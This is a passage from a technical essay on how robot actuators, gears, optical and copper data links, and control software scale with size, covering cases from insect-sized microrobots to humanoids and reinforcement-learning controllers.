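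Gears become stronger relative to their load as a robot shrinks. *Design, Manufacturing, Tribology, and Performance of Microgears and Microgear Trains* estimates that the force a gear tooth can bear grows as L². That force acts at a radius proportional to L, so the gear's torque limit grows as L³. A half-size gear can transmit 1/8 of the torque, twice what a half-size robot of the same density needs. The estimate leaves out manufacturing errors, which don't necessarily shrink with the gear.

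Factory robots have to lift parts as well as walk, and those parts don't shrink with the robot. The weight an arm can hold at full stretch is proportional to its joint torque divided by its length. If torque grows as L^3.5, that weight grows as L^2.5. If we ignore the arm's own weight, halving the size of a robot that can hold 10 kg would reduce its maximum load to about 1.8 kg and halve its reach. Shrinking robots could speed up their production, as Forethought expects, but the smaller robots could build only smaller or lighter things unless they worked in groups or used machines to do the lifting.

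### Why insect-sized robots need different drives

A small robot falls over quickly. The time scale for toppling is about √(L/g), where L is leg length and g is gravitational acceleration. This is 320 ms for a robot with 1 m legs and 50 ms for Zippy. Electronics can easily respond in that time, but they also have to fit inside the body.

Zippy has no room for an encoder, the sensor that measures a motor's position. Mugatu uses position feedback to follow a smooth command, while Zippy's motor pushes fully in one direction and then fully in the other, and mechanical stops limit the swing. Oke and colleagues conclude that this workaround allowed Zippy to walk faster for its size. Mechanical stops can replace a sensor in a leg that repeats one movement, but they would be much less useful in a finger, which has to hold many different positions.

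Friction also becomes harder to overcome as a robot shrinks, because its weight falls with its volume, while the forces that make surfaces stick together depend more on their area. *Arthropod‐Inspired Miniature Modular Vibration Direct‐Drive Robot With Untethered Locomotion* describes four-, six- and eight-legged modules that move by shaking, the smallest of which is 39 mm long. Below 0.6 volts, their motors can't overcome static friction, and running them for long above 2.4 volts overheats the coils. Between those voltages, the modules reach about 0.55 m/s.

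Piezoelectric actuators have no coils. They contain a ceramic that changes shape when a voltage is applied, and a thin strip of it can bend back and forth to drive a leg without gears or a rotor. If the electric field stays the same, the force grows as L² while the weight grows as L³, so a smaller actuator produces more force for its weight. A motor's magnetic force at constant current density grows as L³, so its force per unit weight stays the same as it shrinks.

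*Scaling down an insect-size microrobot, HAMR-VI into HAMR-Jr* (Jayaram, Shum and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test of how well scaling down a robot works. HAMR-VI was a four-legged piezoelectric robot that was 45 mm long and weighed 1.43 g. HAMR-Jr was 22.5 mm long, weighed 0.32 g and kept eight independently driven degrees of freedom.

The team couldn't get suitable materials in the right thickness, so they halved the robot's length and width but kept its thickness, which should have reduced the mass to a quarter. Their formulas predicted that each actuator would produce the same force but move its tip only a quarter as far. The legs would be stiffer relative to the robot's mass, so they could move about four times as fast. This would make up for the shorter strides and let the small robot run slightly faster than the large one.

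HAMR-Jr reached 0.31 m/s, or nearly 14 body lengths a second, at 200 strides a second. This was fast for its size but slower than predicted. Its natural leg frequencies had risen less than threefold, and high-speed video showed its feet slipping. The team suspected that the laser used to cut the parts had changed their mechanical properties. HAMR-Jr could carry a load equal to its own weight without slowing much, while HAMR-VI could carry twice its own weight.

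HAMR-Jr's actuators ran at 200 volts. A single lithium battery cell supplies about 3.7 volts, so a robot that carried its own power would need electronics to raise the voltage more than fiftyfold. These electronics take up space and add weight, and unlike the leg they drive, they don't get simpler as the robot shrinks. At its most efficient, HAMR-Jr used about 34 joules to move each newton of its weight one metre, compared with roughly 0.3 joules for a walking person.

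Electrostatic actuators use the attraction between charged surfaces. At a fixed voltage, shrinking the surfaces reduces the force, but narrowing the gap between them increases it by the same factor. Spletzer found that the power of such a motor doesn't depend on its size. Halving a motor's dimensions would then multiply its power per kilogram by eight. As the gap narrows, however, the field in it eventually becomes strong enough to cause a spark or damage the insulation.

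These laws favour piezoelectric and electrostatic drives at small sizes but don't rule out magnetic ones. *A wireless controlled robotic insect with ultrafast untethered running speeds* describes a small robot that runs without a cable, using an electromagnetic drive. In its analysis, magnetic force grows as L², as piezoelectric force does. Small magnetic drives can therefore work well if their coils can carry enough current without overheating.

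### Microscopic robots that run on light

At still smaller sizes, even a wire is too heavy. A cube of silicon 0.1 mm across weighs about 2.3 micrograms. A copper wire half as thick and 1 cm long would weigh about 75 times as much.

Lassiter, Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in *Microscopic robots that sense, think, act, and compute* (2025) by using light to power and program their robots. The robots carry their own sensors and computing circuits, so the light doesn't have to steer every movement.

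Light is a better source of power for a microscopic robot than for a humanoid because the power a robot can collect depends on its surface, while its mass depends on its volume. Suppose a solar cell covers the top of the silicon cube and turns 20% of light as bright as full sun into electricity:

1,000 W/m² × (0.0001 m)² × 0.2 = 2 microwatts

That is about 860 watts per kilogram, more than twice what muscle produces at its best. A 70 kg humanoid with half a square metre of the same cells would get 100 watts, or 1.4 watts per kilogram, which is too little to walk far. One flashing lamp can also send a program to many microscopic robots at once.

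But two microwatts has to power the robot's computer as well as its movement, and a robot without a battery stops when the light goes out. The chip also has little space for memory. A square chip 0.1 mm across has a ten-thousandth of the area of one 1 cm across, so with the same manufacturing process it can hold only about a ten-thousandth as much memory.

Oke and colleagues cite Lassiter and colleagues' work as an example of small robots for micromanufacturing. Robots this small can't assemble humanoids, since a 1 g screw weighs about 430,000 times as much as the silicon cube. Their success shows that light can replace both the power and data cables in a robot with hardly any mass to move, but a humanoid's knee needs hundreds of watts, more than 100 million times as much power as one of these robots uses.

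### What limits large robots

A larger robot has more torque but also more weight to support. Hamkins (2026) explains in *Why human giants defy the laws of physics* that a scaled-up human body would collapse under its own weight unless its proportions changed. Doubling a body's dimensions makes it eight times as heavy but gives its legs only four times the cross-section, so the stress in them doubles. Designers can thicken the legs, which adds more weight, or use lighter structures. In Oke and colleagues' survey, density falls as bipeds get larger, which suggests that designers often choose lighter structures.

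Gears have the same problem. By the microgear estimate, a gear twice as large in every dimension can transmit eight times the torque, but a robot scaled up the same way, at the same density, needs 16 times the torque. The larger robot would need stronger gears or gears that are larger relative to its body.

The motors may scale better. If complete actuators keep following Nguyen and colleagues' trend, doubling their size would give about 23 times the torque, more than the robot needs. Oke and colleagues also conclude that motors should produce enough torque if a biped's mass grows only as L². If its mass grows as L³, the required torque rises about as fast as the torque predicted by the more optimistic motor scaling laws.

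Fitting bigger motors can defeat its own purpose, because the robot has to move their extra weight. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) describes a robot whose designers used a model of the whole arm to choose motors and gearboxes, since each upgrade also increased the torque needed for a given stroke. In a revised design, they fitted the next larger motors at the first two joints and saved weight at the sixth by replacing steel gears with plastic ones.

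Maximum joint speed also falls as a robot gets larger. A spinning part breaks apart if its rim moves too fast, and a larger part reaches that rim speed at fewer turns per second. The maximum turning speed is therefore proportional to 1/L, while the joint speed needed for walking is proportional to 1/√L. Doubling a robot's size cuts the maximum by 50% but the requirement by only 29%. A humanoid's motors may be able to turn faster than walking requires, but the margin is smaller in larger robots.

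Walking also takes more power per kilogram in a larger robot. Power is torque times angular speed, so it grows as mL × 1/√L, or m√L. A robot with legs four times as long needs twice as much power per kilogram.

*Comparative Design, Scaling, and Control of Appendages for Inertial Reorientation* (2015) finds a similar mild penalty for robots that swing a tail to turn their bodies. However, between a small robot and one about 50 times as heavy, motor quality mattered more than size. The small robot devoted a larger share of its mass to the tail motor because it used a cheap motor and the large robot used a better one.

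Designers of large legged machines can also use hydraulic actuators, which push with pressurised fluid. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) notes that these deliver more power for their weight than electric motors. *Scaling of maximum net force output by motors used for locomotion* (2005) finds that material stress limits every kind of motor above a mass of about 4,400 kg. Beyond that point, maximum force grows only as mass^0.67, so force per kilogram falls as motors get bigger. The motors in humanoid joints are far below this limit.

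Although a larger body might allow more speed, enlarging a robot without redesigning its drive can make it slower. Popular Science's *Scalable robot fish can easily swim in a creek or lake* describes a swimming robot that engineers built at lengths of about 0.6, 1.1 and 2.7 m. All three versions used the same motor-and-tendon arrangement, with thicker rods in the larger tails. The largest held its course best when disturbed but was the slowest and least efficient.

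Falls become much more dangerous as robots get larger. If a 70 kg humanoid 1.6 m tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the ground at about 6.9 m/s and the fall releases about 550 joules. A robot of twice the height and the same density would weigh 560 kg, and its head would land at 9.7 m/s. The fall would release 8,800 joules, 16 times as much, but the robot's structure would have only four times the cross-section. The taller robot would take about 40% longer to fall, which gives its controller more time to react, but it would need a leg strong enough to stop half a tonne to catch itself. Anyone working nearby would also be in far greater danger.

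## What optical links can and cannot replace

Robots of every size have to move data and power across their joints. Light could carry both, though power is much harder to send this way.

### From voltage to light and back

Suppose a camera in a robot's palm sends images to a computer in the torso. The camera outputs ones and zeros as changes in voltage. A driver circuit uses the voltage to control a tiny laser, which shines brightly for a 1 and dimly for a 0. The flashes travel along the core of a thin glass fibre, reflecting off its boundary as light does in the soft waveguides that sense touch. At the far end, a photodiode turns the light into a weak current, and an amplifier converts this into voltages that the computer can read. The link therefore needs electronic transceivers at both ends, and these need electrical power.

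KDPOF's *nGBASE-AU* (2023) describes the version of this link in IEEE 802.3cz, a 2023 standard for cars. KDPOF designs chips for such links. The laser emits infrared light at a wavelength of 980 nanometres. The fibre's core is 0.05 mm across, the surrounding glass brings the diameter to 0.125 mm, and a plastic coating brings it to 0.25 mm, according to *Advanced Multigigabit Glass Optical Fiber Automotive Ethernet Link and Test Solutions* (2023), by Harshbarger, Donthu and Chang. Two of the three work for Corning, which makes fibre, and the third works for Keysight, which sells test equipment.

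Light in a fibre is barely faster than an electrical signal in a cable. Baumer lists a delay of 5.2 nanoseconds per metre for one of its copper network cables, and the data sheet for Beckhoff's *ZB9021* lists 5.3. Light takes 3.3 nanoseconds to cross a metre of empty space, but about 4.9 nanoseconds to cross a metre of this kind of fibre, because the glass has a refractive index of about 1.48. Over 2 m, the fibre saves about 0.6 nanoseconds.

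The transceivers make a larger difference. At 10 Gbit/s, KDPOF puts the delay at 1.1 microseconds for the optical version and 2.0 for the copper one, which has to rearrange the data to protect it from bursts of noise. An optical link therefore saves 0.9 microseconds each way, or 1.8 per round trip, which is less than 0.003% of the 68 ms taken by the leg movement timed earlier.

### The case for fibre in a robot

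Fibre's main attraction is how much data it can carry. Copper weakens a signal more as the data rate rises, so faster copper links need better screening and more signal processing. According to KDPOF, an optical cable stays the same size from 1 to 100 Gbit/s. At 50 Gbit/s, the fastest rate in the car standard, one fibre could carry uncompressed video from 16 high-definition cameras. A designer could fit better cameras later without rewiring the arm.

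Fibre also keeps out electrical noise, because glass conducts no current. In *Automotive Optical Multi Gig*, a proposal to start work on the car standard, Pardo (2019) explains how the noise gets into copper. Currents of up to 600 amperes flow through a car and create small voltage differences between its electronic units. These can push up to 6 amperes through the metal screen of a data cable, and the screen can also act as an antenna. Pardo is the chief executive of KDPOF and has a product to sell. AthenaZero's power supply peaks at 300 amperes, so a robot could have a similar problem in a much smaller space.

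The best argument for fibre in a moving joint may be that it doesn't need a screen, the part that failed first in McCorquodale's bending tests. Twisting can damage screens too, according to Machinery's *Twistable cable supports high data rates*, which describes a fibre cable for robots.

A fibre electrically isolates the devices it connects, so a fault in a motor drive can't send a damaging current through the data line to the main computer. But a camera or motor drive at the end of an arm still needs power. Pardo's *Automotive Optical Multi-Gig PHY* (2019) describes hybrid cables in which copper power wires run beside the fibre. These cables protect the data from noise, but the copper still bends with the joint. Complete isolation would also require an isolated power supply.

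Light can cross a rotating joint without contact. In an optical rotary joint, a lens at the end of one fibre turns its light into a parallel beam along the joint's axis. A second lens, across a small gap, focuses the beam into the next fibre. Since the beam runs along the axis, either side can turn any number of times without bending a fibre or rubbing a contact. But the bearings have to hold the lenses steady. If the second lens has a focal length of 2 mm, tilting it by half a degree moves the focused spot by 0.017 mm, a third of the width of the fibre's core.

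A knee or elbow turns less than a full circle, so a flexible cable can usually bend with it. The motors beyond the joint also need power, which has to come through a cable or a slip ring, whose metal brushes slowly wear as they slide along a rotating ring. An optical rotary joint therefore makes most sense in a wrist or waist that turns without limit and already has a slip ring for power. Short-range radio can also carry data across a small gap there instead.

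### Copper and fibre through the same arm

To compare the two, suppose that a robot's arm needs a 2 m cable that carries 10 Gbit/s, enough for three uncompressed high-definition cameras. Harshbarger and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that fibre usually makes economic sense once the data rate multiplied by the distance reaches 100 Gbit/s·m. The arm reaches only a fifth of that:

10 Gbit/s × 2 m = 20 Gbit/s·m

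The same cable would have to carry 50 Gbit/s to reach the threshold. The rule comes from a 2011 paper, and both technologies have improved since then, so the threshold may have moved.

How much weight fibre saves depends on how much protection the cable needs. Baumer's 10 Gbit/s cable has four pairs of copper wires, is 8.9 mm thick and weighs 116.6 g per metre, or 233 g for 2 m. A bare glass fibre weighs less than a tenth of a gram per metre, but a robot's cable needs padding and a tough jacket. ChipsFind's reseller listing *CFROBOT5.500* gives a thickness of 8.5 mm for a two-fibre robot cable from igus, almost as thick as the copper one. If that cable were solid plastic about as dense as water, 2 m would weigh about 114 g.

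Copper can also be lighter. Ethernovia's *ENT11100* (2024) chip carries 10 Gbit/s over a single twisted pair more than 15 m long. If each wire has a copper cross-section of 0.14 mm², the pair contains about 2.5 g of copper per metre. If insulation, a screen and a jacket bring the cable to 25 g per metre, two metres would weigh 50 g, less than half the estimate for the robot-grade fibre cable. A fibre cable with a thinner jacket could be lighter than both, if it survived in the joint.

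Bending a fibre can make light leak out, but modern fibre leaks very little. Harshbarger and colleagues give a loss of no more than 0.1 decibels, about 2% of the light, for two turns around a 15 mm radius. Bending can also break the fibre. The glass is about as thick as the finer copper strands in McCorquodale's tests, so by the same formula it stretches by about the same fraction, 0.42% at this radius. Glass springs back after each bend, but stress can make tiny flaws in its surface grow until the fibre snaps.

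Tests of complete cables don't clearly favour fibre or copper. The data sheets for two igus robot cables, *chainflex® CFROBOT5* (2025) for fibre and *chainflex® CFROBOT8.PLUS* (2025) for copper, list the same minimum numbers of test cycles, 1.5 to 3 million back-and-forth strokes and 3 to 5 million twists. But igus tests the copper cables, which now include a 10 Gbit/s version, under harder conditions, with a bend radius of 63 to 75 mm instead of 115 mm and 360 degrees of twist per metre each way instead of 180. IEN Europe's *Fibre optic bus cable*, though, describes an igus fibre cable for repeated bends with a radius of only 40 mm. In a longer igus test, a fibre cable reached 27 million twists of 180 degrees per metre, compared with the 22 million reported earlier for copper. All these tests twist the cables far less than the 900 degrees per metre in the cramped joint considered earlier.

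| For 10 Gbit/s over 2 m | Copper | Glass fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of cable | 233 g with four pairs, about 50 g with one | About 114 g in a robot-grade jacket |
| Bend radius for repeated movement | 63 to 75 mm | 115 mm, or 40 mm in a special design |
| Long twisting test, 180° per metre | 22 million cycles | 27 million cycles |
| Delay in the cable | 10.4 ns | About 9.8 ns |
| Delay in the transceivers | 2.0 µs | 1.1 µs |
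| Transceiver power | Higher, according to KDPOF | Lower, according to KDPOF |
| Dirt in a connector | Touching contacts tolerate some dust | A speck can block the light |
| Repair of a break | Crimp or solder the wire | Usually replace the cable |

The masses of the single-pair and fibre cables are estimates, and the bending and twisting figures come from various igus cables, some of which do not carry 10 Gbit/s.

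KDPOF bases its claim about power on the optical transceiver's simpler circuits and gives no figure in watts. Even if an optical link saved a watt at each end, that would be small next to the 96 watts of heat that the motor and gears in a robot's knee produce during climbing.

Dirt matters more for fibre because the light passes through a small area. A round speck 0.035 mm across would cover half the core. The car standard allows for dirt by letting each connector lose up to 2 decibels, or 37% of the light. A 25 Gbit/s link could still work with four such connectors in a row, even though only 16% of the light would get through. When Harshbarger and colleagues tested a clean 40 m cable with four connectors, it lost only 19% of the light. In a separate test, more than 100 hours of vibration caused no notable loss. Technicians still have to keep the connectors clean during assembly and repairs,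 and Pardo's design for a car harness has a dust cap on every optical connector.

A technician can repair a broken copper wire with hand tools, although the repair may not last in a tight joint. Repairing a fibre requires cutting the glass cleanly and lining up two cores, each 0.05 mm across. Fitting a ready-made replacement cable is usually easier, but the technician has to thread it through the arm.

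The optical parts may not cost much. Harshbarger and colleagues cite an average transceiver price of $0.93 per Gbit/s in 2023 and a forecast of $0.36 for 2028. The two 10 Gbit/s transceivers together would cost about $19 at the 2023 price and $7 at the 2028 price. But these averages cover the whole Ethernet market, and parts that can withstand a robot's heat and vibration probably cost more. ChipsFind lists the igus fibre cable at $8.49 a foot, or about $56 for 2 m, so the rugged cable could cost more than the transceivers.

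### If data cables weighed nothing

Fibre could save at most the entire mass of the data cables. If they make up 2% of a 70 kg humanoid, that is 1.4 kg, the mass of 12 m of Baumer's heavy cable. The 2% figure is probably an overestimate for a robot that uses shared buses.

The total saving would be about 3%, including the smaller actuators that a lighter robot could use. Halving the mass of every actuator would save about a third.

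Cable weight matters more in an arm because the shoulder has to lift the cable, but even a weightless cable would reduce the shoulder's torque by less than 1% when the arm holds a 5 kg load straight out. The load takes about 34 N·m to hold, while 0.7 m of Baumer's cable weighs 82 g and takes about 0.28 N·m.

A thin fibre would also resist bending at a joint less than copper does, but the robot-grade fibre cable is almost as thick as the copper one and may not be any more flexible.

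### Powering a knee with laser light

Power over fibre starts with a laser that turns electricity into light. The light travels through a fibre to a photovoltaic converter, which works like a solar cell tuned to the laser's colour and turns the light back into electricity. Sanmartín, Fernández and colleagues, in *High-power optical photovoltaic transmission*, calculate the overall efficiency by multiplying the efficiencies of the three stages:

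overall efficiency = laser × fibre × converter

They put the efficiency of laser diodes at about 50%. *Characterization of Next Generation Power Over Fiber Systems under Cryogenic Conditions* (2026) cites 50 to 55% for earlier converters designed for 808-nanometre light. Fraunhofer ISE's *New laser power converters transmit power further and better* (2025) reports 53.6% at 1,446 nanometres, for use over longer distances. If a short fibre loses nothing, the best case with these figures is:

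0.50 × 1 × 0.55 = 27.5%

The climbing knee described earlier draws 480 watts. Delivering that through fibre would take about 1,745 watts from the robot's battery, 3.6 times as much as the knee uses. The laser would turn about 873 watts of this into heat, and the converter in the knee would turn another 393 watts or so into heat, four times as much as the motor and gears produce. The 1 m copper cable in the earlier example lost only 3.5 watts.

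Delivering enough power is also difficult. In *Delivered Electric Power Improvement of Optically Powered Radio-over-Fiber Systems*, Nomoto, Mamiya and colleagues (2021) delivered up to 43.7 watts of electricity along with data through a single 300 m fibre. The knee would need 11 such fibres, and still six if newer systems could deliver twice as much.

A single fibre would have to carry 873 watts of light to power the knee. In a core 0.05 mm across, that light would be about 440 million times as intense as full sunlight. According to Encyclopedia.pub, very high power density can destroy a fibre, an effect called fibre fuse. Nomoto and colleagues used a double-clad fibre, in which a wider layer of glass around the core can carry the power. A wider fibre would reduce the intensity, but if it broke inside a robot's leg, it could still release hundreds of watts of laser light near people.

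Lasers can deliver more power through open air, where the beam and receiver can be much wider. DARPA (2025), the US defence research agency, recorded more than 800 watts during a 30-second test. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Star Catcher claims new record for wireless optical power transmission* reports the company's claim of more than 1.1 kilowatts. Either amount would be enough for the knee, but these systems are meant for places that cables can't easily reach, and a robot's knee is about a metre from its battery.

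Power over fibre makes more sense for a small sensor that needs complete electrical isolation. At 27.5% efficiency, a sensor that uses 0.1 watts would draw about 0.36 watts from the battery, which is negligible for a humanoid.

### Sending data through open air

An optical link without a fibre has no cable to wear out, but anything opaque can block it. *Light Communication for Controlling Industrial Robots* (Al-Turjman, Cacciagrano and colleagues, 2022) tested one as a replacement for the cable between a robot and the handheld console used to program it. A ceiling lamp sent data to the console by flickering too fast for people to see, and the console replied in infrared. The link connected the console to the robot's controller and did not replace any wiring inside the robot.

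They first tested the link in a laboratory, with the lamp up to 2.5 m from the receiver, and then at industrial sites, where the lamp was about 5 m away. At the greater distance, throughput almost halved and the share of lost packets rose by about 50%. A transparent plastic screen between the operator and the lamp cut throughput by a further 25% and raised the error rate by 20%. In the laboratory, the link could also work by reflecting light off a nearby surface, but at the industrial sites it failed completely without a direct line of sight.

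The average round trip took about 7.7 ms in both settings. About 9 messages in 100,000 took longer than 30 ms, which the team considered unsafe for controlling an arm. The test sent ten messages a second, so a late one would arrive about every 19 minutes. A joint controller needs 1,000 messages a second, and if the same fraction were late at that rate, a late message would arrive about every 11 seconds.

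That delay is about 12 times as long as AthenaZero's wired round trip, but most of it doesn't come from the use of light. The equipment shared its channel by the same rules as Wi-Fi, which add delay. The link was still useful, because the team found that radio interference made Wi-Fi unusable at the sites. An operator can tolerate a few milliseconds of delay, and a robot can stop if someone blocks the light, but a walking robot could fall if a leg loses its commands mid-step. Inside a robot, an open-air link is safer across a short, enclosed gap where nothing can block the light, such as the one in a rotary joint.

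### What cars and aircraft have done

Cars have used optical links for years, even at low data rates. Hamamatsu Photonics, a Japanese maker of optical parts, reports in an article reproduced in Pardo's slides that the industry produced more than 100 million optical transceivers in ten years for MOST, a network for car entertainment systems. The fastest version of MOST carried 150 Mbit/s. Over 10 m, that is 1.5 Gbit/s·m, far below the rule-of-thumb threshold of 100 Gbit/s·m. Low noise and other advantages can therefore justify fibre at data rates well within copper's capacity.

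Engineers have since standardised faster optical links for cars. IEEE 802.3bv covers 1 Gbit/s over plastic fibre. In 2019, Pardo expected the first car with it in 2020 and the first with a multi-gigabit link in 2025. IEEE 802.3cz followed in 2023 with rates of 2.5 to 50 Gbit/s. Flaherty's *First standard for 50Gbit/s optical fibre in automotive* lists targets that include a range of 40 m with up to four connectors, temperatures from −40 to 105 °C, and at least 15 years of operation with 10 failures per billion hours. At 25 Gbit/s, copper reaches only 11 m with two connectors, but that is still several times the length of a robot's arm.

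Carmakers can use both fibre and copper. IEEE Standards Association's *Amendments to IEEE Std 802.3™-2022 Raise The Speed Bar for Automotive Ethernet* presents the fibre standard alongside a new one for faster copper, and Pardo describes the two as complementary even within one car. The fibre standard doesn't guarantee that optical links will sell. In a KDPOF announcement, the technology chief of its partner Hinge Technology cites harsh conditions and demands for low cost and high reliability as obstacles to using them in cars.

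The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, was the first airliner with a fibre-optic avionics network. Sanmartín and colleagues consider fibre well suited to aircraft navigation systems. An airliner has tens of metres of cable and burns fuel carrying it for decades, so fibre can save more there than in a robot. Cars and aircraft show that optical connectors can survive heat and vibration, but they provide little evidence about bending because most of their cables stay in place. A robot's knee could bend its cable more than a million times a year.

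No 2025 or 2026 humanoid has been publicly confirmed to use fibre for its internal data, although makers rarely publish their wiring designs. Optical connectors are available, and Connector Supplier's *Humanoid Robots Reporting for Work* lists them among the parts that the manufacturer Amphenol offers for robots. But the industry seems to be putting most of its effort into better copper wiring. In May 2026, Mogensen, Keller and colleagues argued in *Single Pair Ethernet (SPE) for Humanoid In-Robot Network* for sending a humanoid's data over a single pair of wires. They work for companies such as Texas Instruments and Rosenberger and wrote the paper for an alliance that promotes the technology.

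Texas Instruments lists higher data throughput, lower latency, and thinner and lighter cables as the main challenges for communication inside humanoids. Advocates of fibre name the same needs, but Texas Instruments proposes Ethernet, which can run over copper or fibre. A designer could therefore use copper for most of a robot and fibre only for a link that carries data from many cameras or passes close to an electrically noisy motor drive. Molex chose copper for its August 2026 connector for humanoid joints.

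### Optical links between AI chips

The case for optical links is stronger in the data centres that train a robot's software, where thousands of chips exchange data over longer distances. A 400 Gbit/s link over 10 m comes to 4,000 Gbit/s·m, 40 times the rule-of-thumb threshold. Shainline (2020), in *Optoelectronic Intelligence*, argues that electronics suits computation and light suits communication, because one electronic device can't practically send current to many others at once. Chips therefore share a network and have to wait when it is busy. Shainline's design would use light to connect superconducting circuits cooled to about −269 °C, but at the time its prototype link was about 2,000 times less efficient than a large system would need. Data centres already use ordinary optical links, and faster ones could let developers train larger models or finish training sooner. A better-trained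 controller might waste less of a robot's torque, but it wouldn't increase the torque that the motors produce from a given current.

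## What better software can improve in a robot body

A robot maker can send better control software to every robot of one model overnight, but it can put a better motor only in the robots it builds afterwards. If poor control is the main limit on robots today, better AI could quickly get more work out of existing bodies. If the bodies are already near their limits, AI would help mainly by designing better ones, which takes longer.

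### What people can do with today's robots

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, helps separate the effects of software from those of hardware, because human judgement replaces the robot's software while the motors, gears and sensors stay the same. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset has used NEO, a humanoid made by 1X, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. Robots running on their own software can do some of the same chores, but less dependably. Fang, Li and colleagues note in *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) that even leading models can fail when a camera moves, the workspace changes or an object has a different shape.

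This gap is the main evidence that software is the tighter limit. A reader's comment under Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* applies it to forecasts, arguing that an AI as capable as a person should learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in hours, as people do, without years of robotics research. If such an AI were also cheap to run, factories could profitably use many more robots like today's.

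Robot bodies may be able to do more than teleoperation shows. Operators see through cameras, usually feel little of what the robot touches, and have to steer an arm proportioned differently from their own. Software that reads every sensor directly would avoid these handicaps.

### Good parts and poor runners

In 2024, Burden and four co-authors asked why animals still ran better than robots. They compared the two in five subsystems:

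| Subsystem | Where animals were ahead | Where robots were ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Fat delivers about 50 times as much energy per kilogram as batteries | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram |
| Frame | Bone has a finer internal structure that resists cracks | Carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff for its density |
| Actuation | Muscle fits into more shapes | Motors reach higher peak power per kilogram |
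| Sensing | A human has about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors | Strain gauges detect much smaller changes |
| Control | Brains have far more neurons and connections | Signals arrive at least 1,000 times sooner |

Engineered parts matched or beat biological ones on most measures, so by elimination the team blamed robots' poor running on integration, the way engineers combine the parts. They suspected that engineers couldn't make a machine run as nimbly as an animal even if it had the best of both, including fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles and electronic signalling.

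They gave four reasons. Engineers lack good measures of agility and robustness, so they can't optimise for either. Improving one part can constrain another. Parts can behave differently together than they do alone. There are too many possible combinations to try them all.

The machine is a thought experiment, and the argument doesn't show how much of integration is software. Some of it is mechanical design, such as choosing a spring's stiffness or a knee motor's position. The comparison therefore supports designing the body and controller together at least as much as it supports writing a better controller for an existing body.

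Robots have also become faster since 2024. In 2026, the four-legged robot described earlier ran at over 10 m/s for 86 seconds. It covered at least 860 m, farther than any person has run at that speed. Greyhounds and horses are still faster, and a fast run is little evidence of how well a robot can turn or cross rough ground. But at that speed, the robot's body had become a serious constraint because of motor heat.

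### What a demonstration leaves out

Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics argues that software alone can't make up for the wrong body, because a controller can act on the world only through the robot's friction, inertia and springiness. In his example, a robot may copy a human walk convincingly until it reaches an unexpected step down, where its mechanics strongly affect how it lands.

Hurst notes that factory arms already follow precise paths better than people do, as in spot welding, but people are still better at assembly and at walking over rough ground, which require a softer touch. He doesn't expect AI alone to close this gap. The collision tests described earlier support him, since the geared arm hit much harder before its controller detected the contact. However, teleoperated robots can fold laundry with their current bodies, which suggests that an unsuitable body often makes a delicate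 task slow rather than impossible.

Software can't add much strength either. Inference Magazine cites maximum loads of 9 kg for Robonaut 2's hand and 4 kg for the Shadow dexterous hand, whereas an average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand. A better controller could choose a more secure grip, but the motors, tendons and joints would still set the maximum load. Household demonstrations rarely test this limit because most chores involve light objects.

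Short demonstrations are also a poor test of endurance, because a motor may take longer than the video to overheat. Even the hands mentioned earlier that fail after about 50 heavy grasps would get through most demonstrations.

Reliability takes even more attempts to establish. Suppose that an operator succeeds at all 20 grasps in a demonstration. If the hand actually failed 14% of the time, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be:

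0.86²⁰ = 0.049

A robot hand that fails on 14% of its grasps would still complete a 20-grasp demonstration without a failure about one time in 20, so one perfect demonstration can't rule out a failure rate that high. In a warehouse where the robot makes 8,000 grasps a day, that rate would cause about 1,100 failures a day. To show with 95% confidence that the hand fails less than once in 1,000 grasps, the operator would need about 3,000 successes in a row.

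### How a robot learns from its own attempts

Many new robot controllers are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn largely from recordings of people operating robots. Better training methods alone can greatly improve them. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a new training recipe raised one model's average score on a standard benchmark from 76.5% to 97.1% and let it generate movements 26 times as fast.

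As Fang and colleagues point out, these models usually stop learning once someone installs them, so correcting a failure takes new demonstrations. Reinforcement learning lets a robot improve from its own successes and failures instead. But someone normally has to judge each attempt and put the objects back for the next one. Their system, called FIND, gives most of this work to an AI model that can interpret images:

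1. The model looks at the workspace and finds which tasks on a prepared list are possible.
2. It picks one at random, favouring tasks at which the robot often fails.
3. The robot attempts the task.
4. The model compares images from before and after, and records a success or a failure.
5. The controller learns from the result, and the next task starts from wherever the objects ended up.

For example, after the robot puts a cube into a bowl, it can practise taking the cube out, so a person doesn't have to reset the scene.

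In step 2, each task's weight is 1 minus its success rate over the last 20 attempts, with a small minimum so that the robot keeps practising every task. A task with a 90% success rate gets a weight of 0.1, and one with a 40% success rate gets 0.6. When both are possible, the robot is six times as likely to practise the harder one.

The learning changes only a small part of the controller. Fang and colleagues kept the main model fixed and trained a second network to correct its movements:

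movement = main model's movement + α × correction

The factor α limits the size of the corrections. They start at zero, so the robot begins with the abilities it already had.

Across eight tasks, the success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%, cutting failures by more than a third. In one representative run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, or one every 47 seconds. People had to rearrange the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. They had also written the task list and recorded the initial demonstrations.

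Other robots have improved by similar or larger amounts. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that success rates on four tasks rose from about 30% to 90% within 200 attempts, which would take less than three hours at FIND's pace. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), the average success rate on four tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. The gain was 50 percentage points on a task with a cup but only 5 on a task with a duck, where the robot already succeeded 95% of the time.

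Learning can make a robot faster as well as more reliable. *π∗0.6* (2025) measured throughput, the number of tasks a robot completes successfully in an hour. On easy laundry, the success rate was near its maximum after the first stage of training, but further training still raised throughput. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except a varied mix of laundry. According to the survey, the method more than doubled throughput on the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

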